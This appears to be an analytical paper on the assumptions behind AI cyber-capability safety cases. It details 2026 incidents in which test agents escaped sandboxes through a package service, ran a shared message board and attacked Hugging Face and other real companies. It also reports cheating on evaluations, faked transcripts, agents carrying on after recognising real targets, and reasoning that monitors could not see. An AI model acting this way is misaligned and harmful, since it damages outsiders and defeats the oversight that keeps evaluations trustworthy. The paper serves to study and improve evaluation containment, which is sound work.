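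The exact 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts runs from about 7% to 65%. The test therefore gives only a rough estimate of how often the model would succeed, but it shows that the model can. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes this asymmetry between showing that an ability is present and showing that it is absent. It recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, a standard that a hundred easy or badly run tests would not meet.

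The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished the range in its ten attempts, so the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 26%. However, it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. A safety case that reported only "zero successes" would omit this partial progress, so M's developer should also report how far M got in each of the 100 runs.

The range where Mythos Preview succeeded had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. Failure on such an easy range would support a claim of inability better than failure on a hard one, because a model that can't take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended one.

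Evaluators still need to look at why a model failed. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the parts of the range that involve ordinary office computing.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. AISI reported in its study of the pace of progress that by May this checkpoint had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could be chance, since the intervals overlap widely. But the model had failed "Cooling Tower" in April, so a safety claim based on that failure would have held for only weeks. A safety case therefore has to name the exact version that evaluators tested.

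These successes also serve as a positive control. Suppose M had failed all ten attempts at "The Last Ones" with the same budget. A model with a true success rate of 60% would fail all ten in only about one of every 10,000 such sets of attempts, so M's developer could argue with some confidence that M was weaker than the newer Mythos Preview on this range.

### Whether a test can establish inability

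Barnett and Thiergart argue that current evaluations cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do, mainly because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. This objection still applies to the 3% bound, which covers only the prompts, software and budget that the evaluators used. Running M another 1,000 times would tighten claim 6 but would not reduce the uncertainty in claim 5.

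They also doubt that tests can give early warning. Developers look for weaker abilities that they expect to appear before dangerous ones, but the two could appear together, or the dangerous ones could follow before the next scheduled test. And evaluators can only test for threats they have thought of, which is a problem for claim 2.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, give tests more credit, accepting that observing a model's behaviour is often enough to support claims about narrow limits on its abilities. They object to using the same evidence for broader claims, such as that a model has no hidden objectives or that its potential for catastrophe is limited. A model that hides a property during a test produces the same record as a model without that property.

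By this standard, most of M's case is of the more defensible kind, except for the second half of claim 5, that M did not hold back. The claim about network attacks is narrow and testable, but it includes an assumption about M's motives that the developer cannot settle from the transcripts. Training M on worked solutions can reduce the doubt, within the limits that Barnett and Thiergart describe.

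Seth and Sankarapu define "fragile assurance" as a safety claim that outsiders cannot reproducibly check, or that goes beyond its evidence. Such a claim may still be true. Their "audit gap" is the difference between the model access assumed by the evidence a law accepts and the access independent evaluators get. They find this gap in all seven of the legal and policy texts they examine most closely, including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Their ratings of the texts are partly a matter of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 texts in their full list against the original wording.

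To narrow the gap, they want evaluators to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. For instance, a simple detector trained on the model's internal activity might pick up deception that does not show in the output. They acknowledge that these methods are immature and that a developer could train a model to pass them. If such a detector found no deception in M, that would add some support to claim 5, but it could not replace the attack runs.

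### Claiming only what the test showed

Kaur argues that critics who dismiss safety tests as close to worthless have overcorrected. In this view, a test supports a limited set of statements, and evaluators can work out which ones before they run it. M's developer could replace claim 1 with this:

> M never took control of the practice network in 100 separate attempts with these tools, this software and this computing budget. Its success rate under these conditions is probably below 3%.

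This bounded claim avoids much of Barnett and Thiergart's objection because it doesn't cover better prompts or larger budgets. It still depends on claim 7 and on the attempts being separate. A customer can use it to compare M with another model on the same network, and a regulator can ask for a larger budget or a different network. If someone later finds a fault in the test, the developer knows which number to withdraw.

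A bounded claim is not enough to decide whether to release M. Someone still has to judge how closely the practice network resembles real ones and how hard attackers will try. Readers may also forget the conditions and remember only "below 3%". The developer can make this less likely by putting the conditions in the same sentence as the result.

Kaur shows how a decision-maker could set the number of attempts. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and considers the two equally likely before the test. If the dangerous model would succeed in 1% of attempts and the acceptable model would succeed half as often, the regulator needs at least 914 attempts without a success before approving release. If the dangerous model would succeed in only 0.01% of attempts, the number rises to 92,096. Evaluators can send that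 many short prompts, but running a long network attack that often would be extremely expensive.

Developers rarely publish enough for readers to do these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine developer disclosures, Kaur found only one result that used a yes-or-no measure of harm and gave exact counts of both harmful cases and cases tested. A reader who knows only that a model "did not succeed" cannot tell whether the upper bound is 26% or 3%.

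### Why inability claims are running out

The safety case for M holds only while M keeps failing the tests. According to AISI, no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that rate continued for a year, leading models would handle tasks nearly six times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, though AISI could not tell whether the faster progress would last.

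The tests are also becoming too easy. Both models solved almost all of the longest tasks in AISI's standard set, even with the 2.5 million token limit. To show that a stronger model can't do something, a developer first needs a task that the model fails. AISI is building harder ranges with active defences, but failing one of those would support only a weaker claim, such as that the model can't take over a well-defended network. The developer would have to concede that the model might take over a poorly defended one.

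A developer that runs out of suitable tasks can no longer claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability. It can still say in a system card that its tests do not rule out the danger, which is easier to defend but gives a customer no reason to think the model is safe. The developer then has to argue that safeguards on the released product keep the risk acceptable. Capability tests still help here, because they show how much the safeguards have to prevent. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that the abilities evaluators find are only a minimum. The safeguards may have to handle more dangerous abilities than the tests revealed.

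## What a safety claim assumes about containment

Only claim 7 in M's safety case mentions isolation. It states that M stayed inside the permitted environment and got no help from outside it. Most of the other claims depend on the sandbox too, so a reviewer who checks claim 7 alone will miss some of the ways a leak can weaken the case.

| Claim | What has to be true of the sandbox |
|---|---|
| **1. Inability** | Everything that claims 3 to 7 require |
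| **2. Risk model** | Nothing, because experts produce it without running M |
| **3. Proxy task** | Any stronger model that took over the practice network did so without outside help |
| **4. Setting** | M had the tools and computing budget on record and could not get more elsewhere |
| **5. Elicitation** | The operators described the environment to M accurately, so that staff can interpret what it did |
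| **6. Result** | No run affected another |
| **7. Valid runs** | Nothing crossed the boundary in either direction, and the monitors would have caught it if it had |

These requirements amount to four containment assumptions: M had no outside help, its runs were separate, its briefing was accurate, and the monitors could detect an escape. A fifth assumption, that the test harmed nobody, is not a claim in the tree because the top claim is about the risk of releasing M. The developer needs the fifth assumption to argue that testing M was safe.

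### No outside help

If M could not get answers or help from outside, its score measures its own skill at attacking networks. Help normally raises a score, so a leak doesn't necessarily weaken a claim that M lacks this skill. Failing 100 times would be stronger evidence of inability if M had found a guide to the practice network online.

The damage is less direct. The developer may support claim 3 by showing that a stronger model took over the practice network. If that model had read the solution online, its success doesn't show that skill alone is enough to take over the network, so M's failures are weaker evidence that M lacks the skill. M might also have used its computing budget to look for answers instead of attacking, in which case its score of zero understates its ability. When the claim is instead that a model is good at something, a leaked answer makes the model look more capable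 by inflating its score.

Models do look for shortcuts. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each had to find a hidden string in a simulated environment, under rules that set out which systems it could attack. AISI defined cheating as trying to reach the goal by a shortcut that was out of scope or against the rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Common attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not targets and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

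A language model monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run. AISI's staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used cases of cheating they had found by hand to estimate how much cheating it missed.

All five models tried to cheat. AISI shows the rates in a chart, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs for each model. If the runs were independent, each rate has a sampling error of two or three percentage points either way, so the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI found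 no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks the way developers train a model matters more. It treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases.

These rates count attempts to cheat, so they do not show that 8% to 14% of AISI's scores are wrong. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, those results contain no undetected cheating. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found successful cheating when it searched its old test logs with a similar tool. CAISI staff confirmed each case by hand. In some cases, the model had used the internet.

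Other estimates vary widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark. Each model was given no warning against cheating, a standard warning or a severe one. The paper concludes that cheating inflates reported pass rates far beyond models' real ability, although earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in only 0.3% to 3.4% of runs. Such figures depend on the tasks, the definition of cheating and how hard the auditors look, so M's developer cannot rely on any of them and has to examine its own 100 runs. If M behaved like the models AISI tested, between 8 and 14 of those runs would contain an attempt.

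### Separate runs

The 3% upper bound on M's success rate assumes that the 100 attempts were independent. Even in a sandbox with no outside connection, runs can affect one another through anything they share, such as a storage folder or a practice network that nobody reset.

Sharing between runs can raise or lower the score. If M leaves notes in a shared folder, later runs start with an advantage. A crash is worse for an inability claim. If the first run crashes a server that M needs to attack, the other 99 runs fail whatever M can do. The developer then has evidence from only one attempt, and a single failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%.

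Weaker links between runs also raise the upper bound. With a similarity (ρ) of 0.1 between all 100 runs, the correction for related attempts counts them as about nine independent runs, and the bound rises from 3% to 28%. The developer could still truthfully report that M failed 100 times, and a reader would have no way of knowing how little evidence those failures provide.

### An accurate briefing

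Before a run, the operators tell the model which machines are targets, what is off limits and, often, that the task has a solution. Staff can interpret the model's actions only if they know how accurate this description was.

Suppose the operators tell M that every computer it can reach belongs to the exercise, but a configuration mistake lets it reach a real company's server. If M attacks the server, it has followed its instructions, so the developer would be wrong to conclude that M ignores limits, though the company would suffer the same damage as if it did.

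When AISI asked models about their cheating, they often admitted the action but said it was allowed. AISI suggests that some of them may have misunderstood the rules. The models' own accounts do not settle this, and an ambiguous briefing makes a misunderstanding hard to rule out, which weakens any claim about how the model would behave under clear rules.

Operators sometimes mislead a model on purpose, for example by presenting a practice network as a real company's, because a model that recognises a test may act differently. The evidence can still be useful if the operators record what they told the model and limit their claims accordingly. An accidental mismatch between what the model was told and its actual environment is worse, because the staff who interpret the transcripts don't know about it.

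If the briefing was wrong, the part of claim 5 about M not holding back loses support, as does any argument that relies on M's good conduct. The count of successes may still be valid, provided the mistake did not make the task easier or harder.

### No harm to others

A test can harm an outsider and still give a valid score. Suppose the sandbox's network is open by mistake, and M sends so much traffic to a stranger's server that the server slows down. M learns nothing useful from the server and fails to take over the practice network. The score still measures M's skill at that task, but the developer has harmed someone and can no longer claim that the test was safe.

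A leaked answer has the opposite effect. If a software package inside the sandbox contains the solution and M reads it, the score is invalid, but nobody outside the sandbox is worse off.

Singh and colleagues make a similar distinction in their threat model for AI sandboxes. They call outward harm a "containment breach" and use "evidentiary corruption" for changes to the test environment or its records that create false assurance. The two problems call for different responses from a developer, who would stop the test and help whoever was affected after a containment breach, but withdraw or repeat the measurement after evidentiary corruption.

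The harm a model causes can be evidence about the model. For example, if M broke into a well-defended company's network, that would disprove the claim that M cannot attack real networks.

### Working detection

If M's logs show no escape, M may never have tried to leave the sandbox, in which case the developer has learned something about its conduct. M may also have tried and failed, which would be evidence that the boundary works and a reason not to put M behind a weaker one. Or it may have left unnoticed, in which case the logs are unreliable and the assumptions about outside help and harm are also in doubt.

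The value of a clean log depends on how often the monitors catch an escape. If they catch every escape, 100 independent runs without an alert give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on M's escape rate. If they catch half, the bound is 6%, and if they catch one in ten, it is 30%. A developer that has never measured its monitors can't calculate a bound.

Two simple ways to detect cheating, asking the model and reading its written reasoning, work poorly. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described cheating as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cheating cases. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all in 87% of them, because it decides how much reasoning to write before each action.

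AISI combines its automated monitor with human review and warns that both may work less well on more capable models. It bases its estimate of what the monitor misses on cheating that staff had already found, so the estimate does not account for methods that neither people nor the monitor recognise.

### One misconfigured test

An AISI test shows why a reviewer should ask about each assumption separately. Staff had misconfigured a hacking task, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI reports that the attempt caused no damage and leaked no information, but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

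The briefing was wrong because the task had no solution. The model's failure is therefore no evidence about its hacking ability, and its persistence is only weak evidence of how it would act on a task it could solve. The model also left the permitted environment and used computing resources outside it, so AISI could not have treated the run as a test of the model working alone. The assumption about harm held, as far as AISI could tell. The monitors detected this attempt, but one alert is not enough to estimate how many others they would miss. Nothing in AISI's account suggests that the run affected other runs.

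A single verdict of "contained" or "not contained" would hide most of this and give a developer no way to decide which of its safety claims to keep.

### How reviewers find unstated assumptions

Developers seldom write these assumptions down, so reviewers have to work them out from the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this, using a case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its situation to cause such harm, and it used tests to argue that Gemini did not have both.

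Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for checking whether any credible doubt remains that could change a safety case's conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and listed doubts, so that they would not adopt one another's views. They then checked the scope and logic, weighed the evidence, traced possible routes to harm and wrote "counter-cases", structured arguments that the conclusion does not follow.

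They also drew a diagram of the whole system, because DeepMind had not published one. It showed 11 components, including the language model, its memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who approve its work. DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. The diagram revealed assumptions about the other ten components, such as the assumption that the surrounding software would not supply information the model had failed to find in a test.

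The reviewers found that DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", and they couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness measured essentially the same ability, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. This was one reason they judged the support for the inability claim weak.

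One finding was that DeepMind had not made clear whether it assumed its internal systems were isolated from the rest of the world. Another was that it had not shown that anyone had independently verified the evaluation infrastructure, so a fault in the equipment or interference by the model could have affected the scores.

The reviewers then imagined a safety researcher who runs a test in a sandbox that has far too much authority and an unrestricted internet connection. The researcher wrongly assumes that the model can affect only the test environment, and the model ends up operating beyond the company's oversight, where it could cause severe harm. In this scenario the model needs hacking skill and the ability to plan over long periods. Stealth and situational awareness would help, but they aren't necessary. So even if DeepMind is right that Gemini lacked both, a badly configured test could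 still lead to the harm that DeepMind's safety case was meant to rule out.

Barrett and colleagues consider the scenario moderately plausible without further defences, but it is hypothetical, and they present no evidence that DeepMind ran such a sandbox. They also set out to find flaws in the case, and held it to the standard for a release decision even though DeepMind may have meant it only as research. DeepMind may also have had unpublished supporting documents. These points affect how harshly to judge DeepMind, but the missing assumptions matter just as much to anyone relying on the case.

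A reviewer could use the same technique on M. The drawing would include the server that supplies software packages, any storage that runs might share, and the program that scores them. For each one, the reviewer would ask which claim would fail if it did not work as described. For example, a package server with internet access threatens the assumption that M had no outside help, and M's developer may never have thought of that server as part of the sandbox.

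### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Outsiders would need to infer less if developers had to list their assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require this of any developer whose safety argument relies on evaluations. The developer would publish each assumption with a justification, leaving out details that could help an attacker, and outside experts would assess it. Development would have to stop if the evaluations revealed unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate.

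Their list covers threats, proxy tasks and elicitation, much as claims 2, 3 and 5 do for M, and adds seven assumptions behind forecasts about future models. It does not include isolation of the test environment, though they say the list is not exhaustive. They mention that a model might break out of containment as a danger in itself, but not as something that could invalidate a test. The five containment assumptions would be a natural addition to the list.

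An entry for M might state that operators rebuilt the practice network before every run and gave each run its own storage, and cite the build logs for all 100 runs so that experts could check the claim. Containment assumptions are often easier to justify this way than assumptions about elicitation, because no log can show that evaluators found the best possible prompt.

Barnett and Thiergart want development of high-risk systems to stop unless the assumptions behind safety tests hold with very high probability, yet they concede that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified. Applying this rule strictly could halt much of frontier AI development. They would still let developers run and report tests whose assumptions are in doubt, but not use those tests to argue that a system is safe.

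*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more flexible approach, the "Validity Case", in which an organisation must substantiate a claim, limit reliance on it to what the evidence supports, and allow others to challenge and correct it. How much evidence is needed depends on how severe an error would be, whether it is reversible, and what alternatives exist. The paper also cautions that completing a documentation checklist does not show that the evidence supports the claim. The same applies to declaring a list of assumptions. A developer could copy the five assumptions into every system card without checking any of them, so the outside review matters more than the list.

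### Tying each result to its boundary and evidence

In June 2026, Singh and colleagues published a more detailed framework for connecting a result to its assumptions. The developer describes the sandbox, the assumptions, the means of intervention and the measurements, then reports what the system did in the scenarios that were run. The result supports a claim about the released system only as far as those assumptions justify it.

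The assumptions fall under six headings. Fidelity is how closely the environment resembles the real one, and coverage is which events and attacks the test included. Observability is what the monitors could not see, and containment is how much harm the test could do. Transfer is the reason for extending the result to real use, and governance is who reviews the records. Harm to others fits easily under containment, and working detection fits easily under observability. Help that enters from outside fits awkwardly because Singh and colleagues define containment by the harm a test can cause, so a developer who filled in all six headings could easily leave it out.

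Reviewers then grade the evidence on 15 dimensions, such as observability and reproducibility, as strong, moderate, weak, absent or unclear. An unclear grade counts as absent when they decide what a claim may rest on. The overall limit is the lowest grade on any dimension the claim needs:

L(D) = min e(d), for every d in Rel(D)

D is the claim, Rel(D) is the set of dimensions it requires, and e(d) is the grade on each dimension d in that set. Suppose M's developer has excellent transcripts but only weak evidence of what crossed the network boundary. If the claim needs that evidence, it can be rated no higher than weak, and more runs would not raise that limit.

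One worked example is an agent that completes tasks on practice websites with simulated tools. The records of its actions may be strong, but they include no evidence that permission controls would contain it on real accounts. The claim that it is safe with real accounts therefore gets the lowest grade, "absent". The narrower claim that it completed the tasks with its sandbox tools can still stand.

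The limit is not a probability of safety, and strong grades on every dimension would not prove that a claim is true. Assigning the grades and choosing which dimensions a claim needs both require judgement. Singh and colleagues say that nobody may drop a dimension merely because its grade is inconvenient. After an escape, M's developer would have an interest in arguing that containment had never mattered to the score. That argument would be more convincing if, before running the test, the developer had listed the dimensions the claim needed.

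## The containment failures disclosed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, models under test broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. The cases can be compared on the five containment assumptions (no outside help, separate runs, an accurate briefing, no harm to others and working detection), all of which failed in the largest case.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the model is given a program with a specified flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string, or "flag", as proof. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the benchmark on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model of similar size that it never intended to release. Staff switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests and let some agents reason for far longer than any customer can.

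The agents had no direct connection to the internet, and each was supposed to work alone. They installed software through a package service that OpenAI hosted on its research network. The service could reach the internet to fetch packages, and many agents logged in to it with the same credentials. OpenAI was in effect assuming that the service would give agents only packages. But the agents found flaws in the service that OpenAI did not know about.

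In its August technical report, OpenAI traces the problem to training runs in the spring. On 8 May, it unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to get online through the package service, failed, and left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file left a note in the service asking whether anyone had it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began writing their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, partly by following tips on the board. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access.

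A month later, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Agents kept using the service heavily until it crashed late on 4 July.

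The crash prompted a fuller investigation. Responders found an administrator account that no employee had created, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July they brought a rebuilt version online with the known flaws blocked. The rebuild also wiped the message board. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders in charge of this response did not know about the message board or what it meant that agents were communicating. Yet responders had identified the board on 27 June and another team had seen it in May, so others at OpenAI already had the information needed to question the restart.

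Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, through another flaw in the same service. They set up a new message board the same day. On 9 July, they took over a customer's program on the cloud platform Modal and used it as a base for further attacks. Modal says its platform was not compromised. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them on the board.

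The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers. Less than 13 hours after getting into the first server, they had administrator-level control across several groups of machines. They collected passwords and keys for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code storage and staff messaging, downloaded four private code repositories, and reached some private data. OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was affected.

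GPT-5.6 Sol agents also damaged other people's tests by copying some private evaluation data into a public Hugging Face dataset. Developers keep such data private so that models cannot learn the answers in advance. Anyone who relies on this data now has to consider whether a model has already seen it.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring raised a new alert on 19 July, by which time agents had also taken control of a cluster of its research computers. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and OpenAI concluded that its models were probably the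 attackers. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

The source of the attack was identified 12 days after the agents regained internet access and a week after the victim ended the attack. OpenAI's monitors did raise alarms in June and early July, so a reviewer who asked only whether the sandbox had monitoring would have been satisfied.

### Tasks that nobody had solved

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

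Agents given an impossible task rarely gave up. The longer they reasoned, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and find the board. OpenAI had chosen the long reasoning times to better measure what the models could do, so the effort to improve elicitation also made containment harder. The briefing assumption had failed too, because the instructions told agents to use a particular flaw that, for many tasks, could not produce a working attack.

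ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that no model had solved. The estimate may be too high, which could explain some of the difference. But OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only whether an agent had the right flag, not how the agent got it, so models may have "solved" dozens of impossible tasks by routes the designers did not intend. A customer who saw only the overall score could not tell how much of it measured skill at writing attacks.

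The leak in May might also have shaped the models that OpenAI tested in July. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more as training went on. The rate of unauthorised data sharing also rose sharply. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which would have encouraged more of it. A failure of isolation in training can therefore weaken claims about a model's later conduct, even if evaluators test the model in a perfectly sealed sandbox.

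### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board. Those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

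The count shows how badly the assumption that runs were separate had failed. Some agents coordinated the work of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. A safety case cannot use the result of such a run as a measure of what one model can do, or of what a known number of copies can do together.

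Agents often recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task but joined anyway, because they thought the group's research would be useful and were generally inclined to help one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began took part.

OpenAI and the outside researchers differ over why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI stresses that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues say they were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked. The agents could work out the correct flags within hours of setting up the board, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI had never switched on. OpenAI's summary also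 mentions this mistaken belief, so the two accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact. The difference still affects the repair, because better isolation keeps agents away from answers, but an agent trying to deceive the scorer might find something to tamper with inside the sandbox.

Agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained commands or outputs that an agent had faked. The researchers noticed only small, obvious trials. They could not rule out subtler ones, and they expect the true share was somewhat higher. They found no case of an agent erasing its past actions from the log.

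These findings have several limits, most of which the researchers set out themselves:

- They spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July. The training incidents in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network and the quality of OpenAI's response were all out of scope.
- They could not run the research model, and they depended on OpenAI to supply the data. They estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.
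- There was far too much text for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not exclude the possibility that it misled them.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

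METR took no payment for the work, although OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in computing credits. The researchers admit that some of their wording was influenced by worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions. The broad picture is well supported by both the messages and the transcripts, but the exact shares and the accounts of what agents were thinking deserve more caution.

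The researchers published on the same day as OpenAI, without having seen its report beforehand. Nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed its account of the decision on 27 June. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs.

### Anthropic's search of its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have obtained internet access. The review found six runs in which a model reached the internet and broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

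All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments hosted by Irregular. The prompt described the environment to Claude as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines it used were connected to the internet, so the models did not have to bypass any barrier to get out. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had checked every possible connection before the tests or watched the runs as they happened.

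In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its practice target, a made-up company, and found a real company with the same name online. It took passwords and keys and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In each run, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then wrongly concluded that its whole environment was staged, partly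 because the machines' date was in 2026.

In the sixth run, an unreleased research model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified the three incidents. On 27 July it informed Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic and Irregular had both held transcripts of real break-ins, in some cases for about three months, without knowing it.

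Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, ended in a break-in, but this rate is a poor estimate of how often isolation failed. A model that went online, read something useful and returned to its task would have contaminated its score without being counted among the six. Anthropic's post gives no figure for such runs, so it does not show how many of the company's published scores the open connection might have affected.

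Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because Claude had a false description of its surroundings. That explanation is persuasive for the early part of each run but weaker for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that it had reached a real company. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

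Anthropic also points out that its newest model was the only one to stop by itself, and suggests that more advanced models may respond better. This suggestion rests on a comparison of three models in three different situations, with only one run for two of them, and Anthropic acknowledges that it was not a controlled experiment. At the end of July, the company was discussing with METR an independent review that would include access to all the transcripts.

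### Four developers and one evaluator

Irregular is an Israeli company that tests unreleased models for most of the leading American developers. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports that it has about 45 employees and describes a typical test. Irregular tells the model that it is in a safe environment, often one with no internet connection, and that it should do whatever is necessary to reach its goal. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and Irregular scores the model on the techniques it tries. These instructions are reasonable in a sealed environment, but they encourage a model with an open connection to attack anything it can find.

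OpenAI disclosed its own incident at Irregular on 4 August. The test was another capture-the-flag exercise meant to be cut off from the internet, but OpenAI says a misconfiguration "allowed models to access the public internet". According to a passage of OpenAI's post quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2026), the target's invented name happened to match a real domain, and the model mistook the real website for part of the simulation and attacked it. This closely resembles what Opus 4.7 did. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, names GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in the incidents that Irregular's clients disclosed.

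Meta next disclosed that one of its models had also compromised an outside system after getting online during a test. Meta said it had learned of the case from Irregular, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian account of CNBC's reporting. The company promised a full retrospective once it had established the facts. Until it publishes one, outsiders have little information for judging how serious the case was.

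Google was the last of the four to disclose. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four developers in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. Anthropic had alerted Irregular on 27 July, before Irregular notified it, and Irregular accepts that Anthropic was the first to raise the problem. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts therefore appears to have exposed a fault that also affected the other three developers. As far as the public accounts show, none of those three had found it independently.

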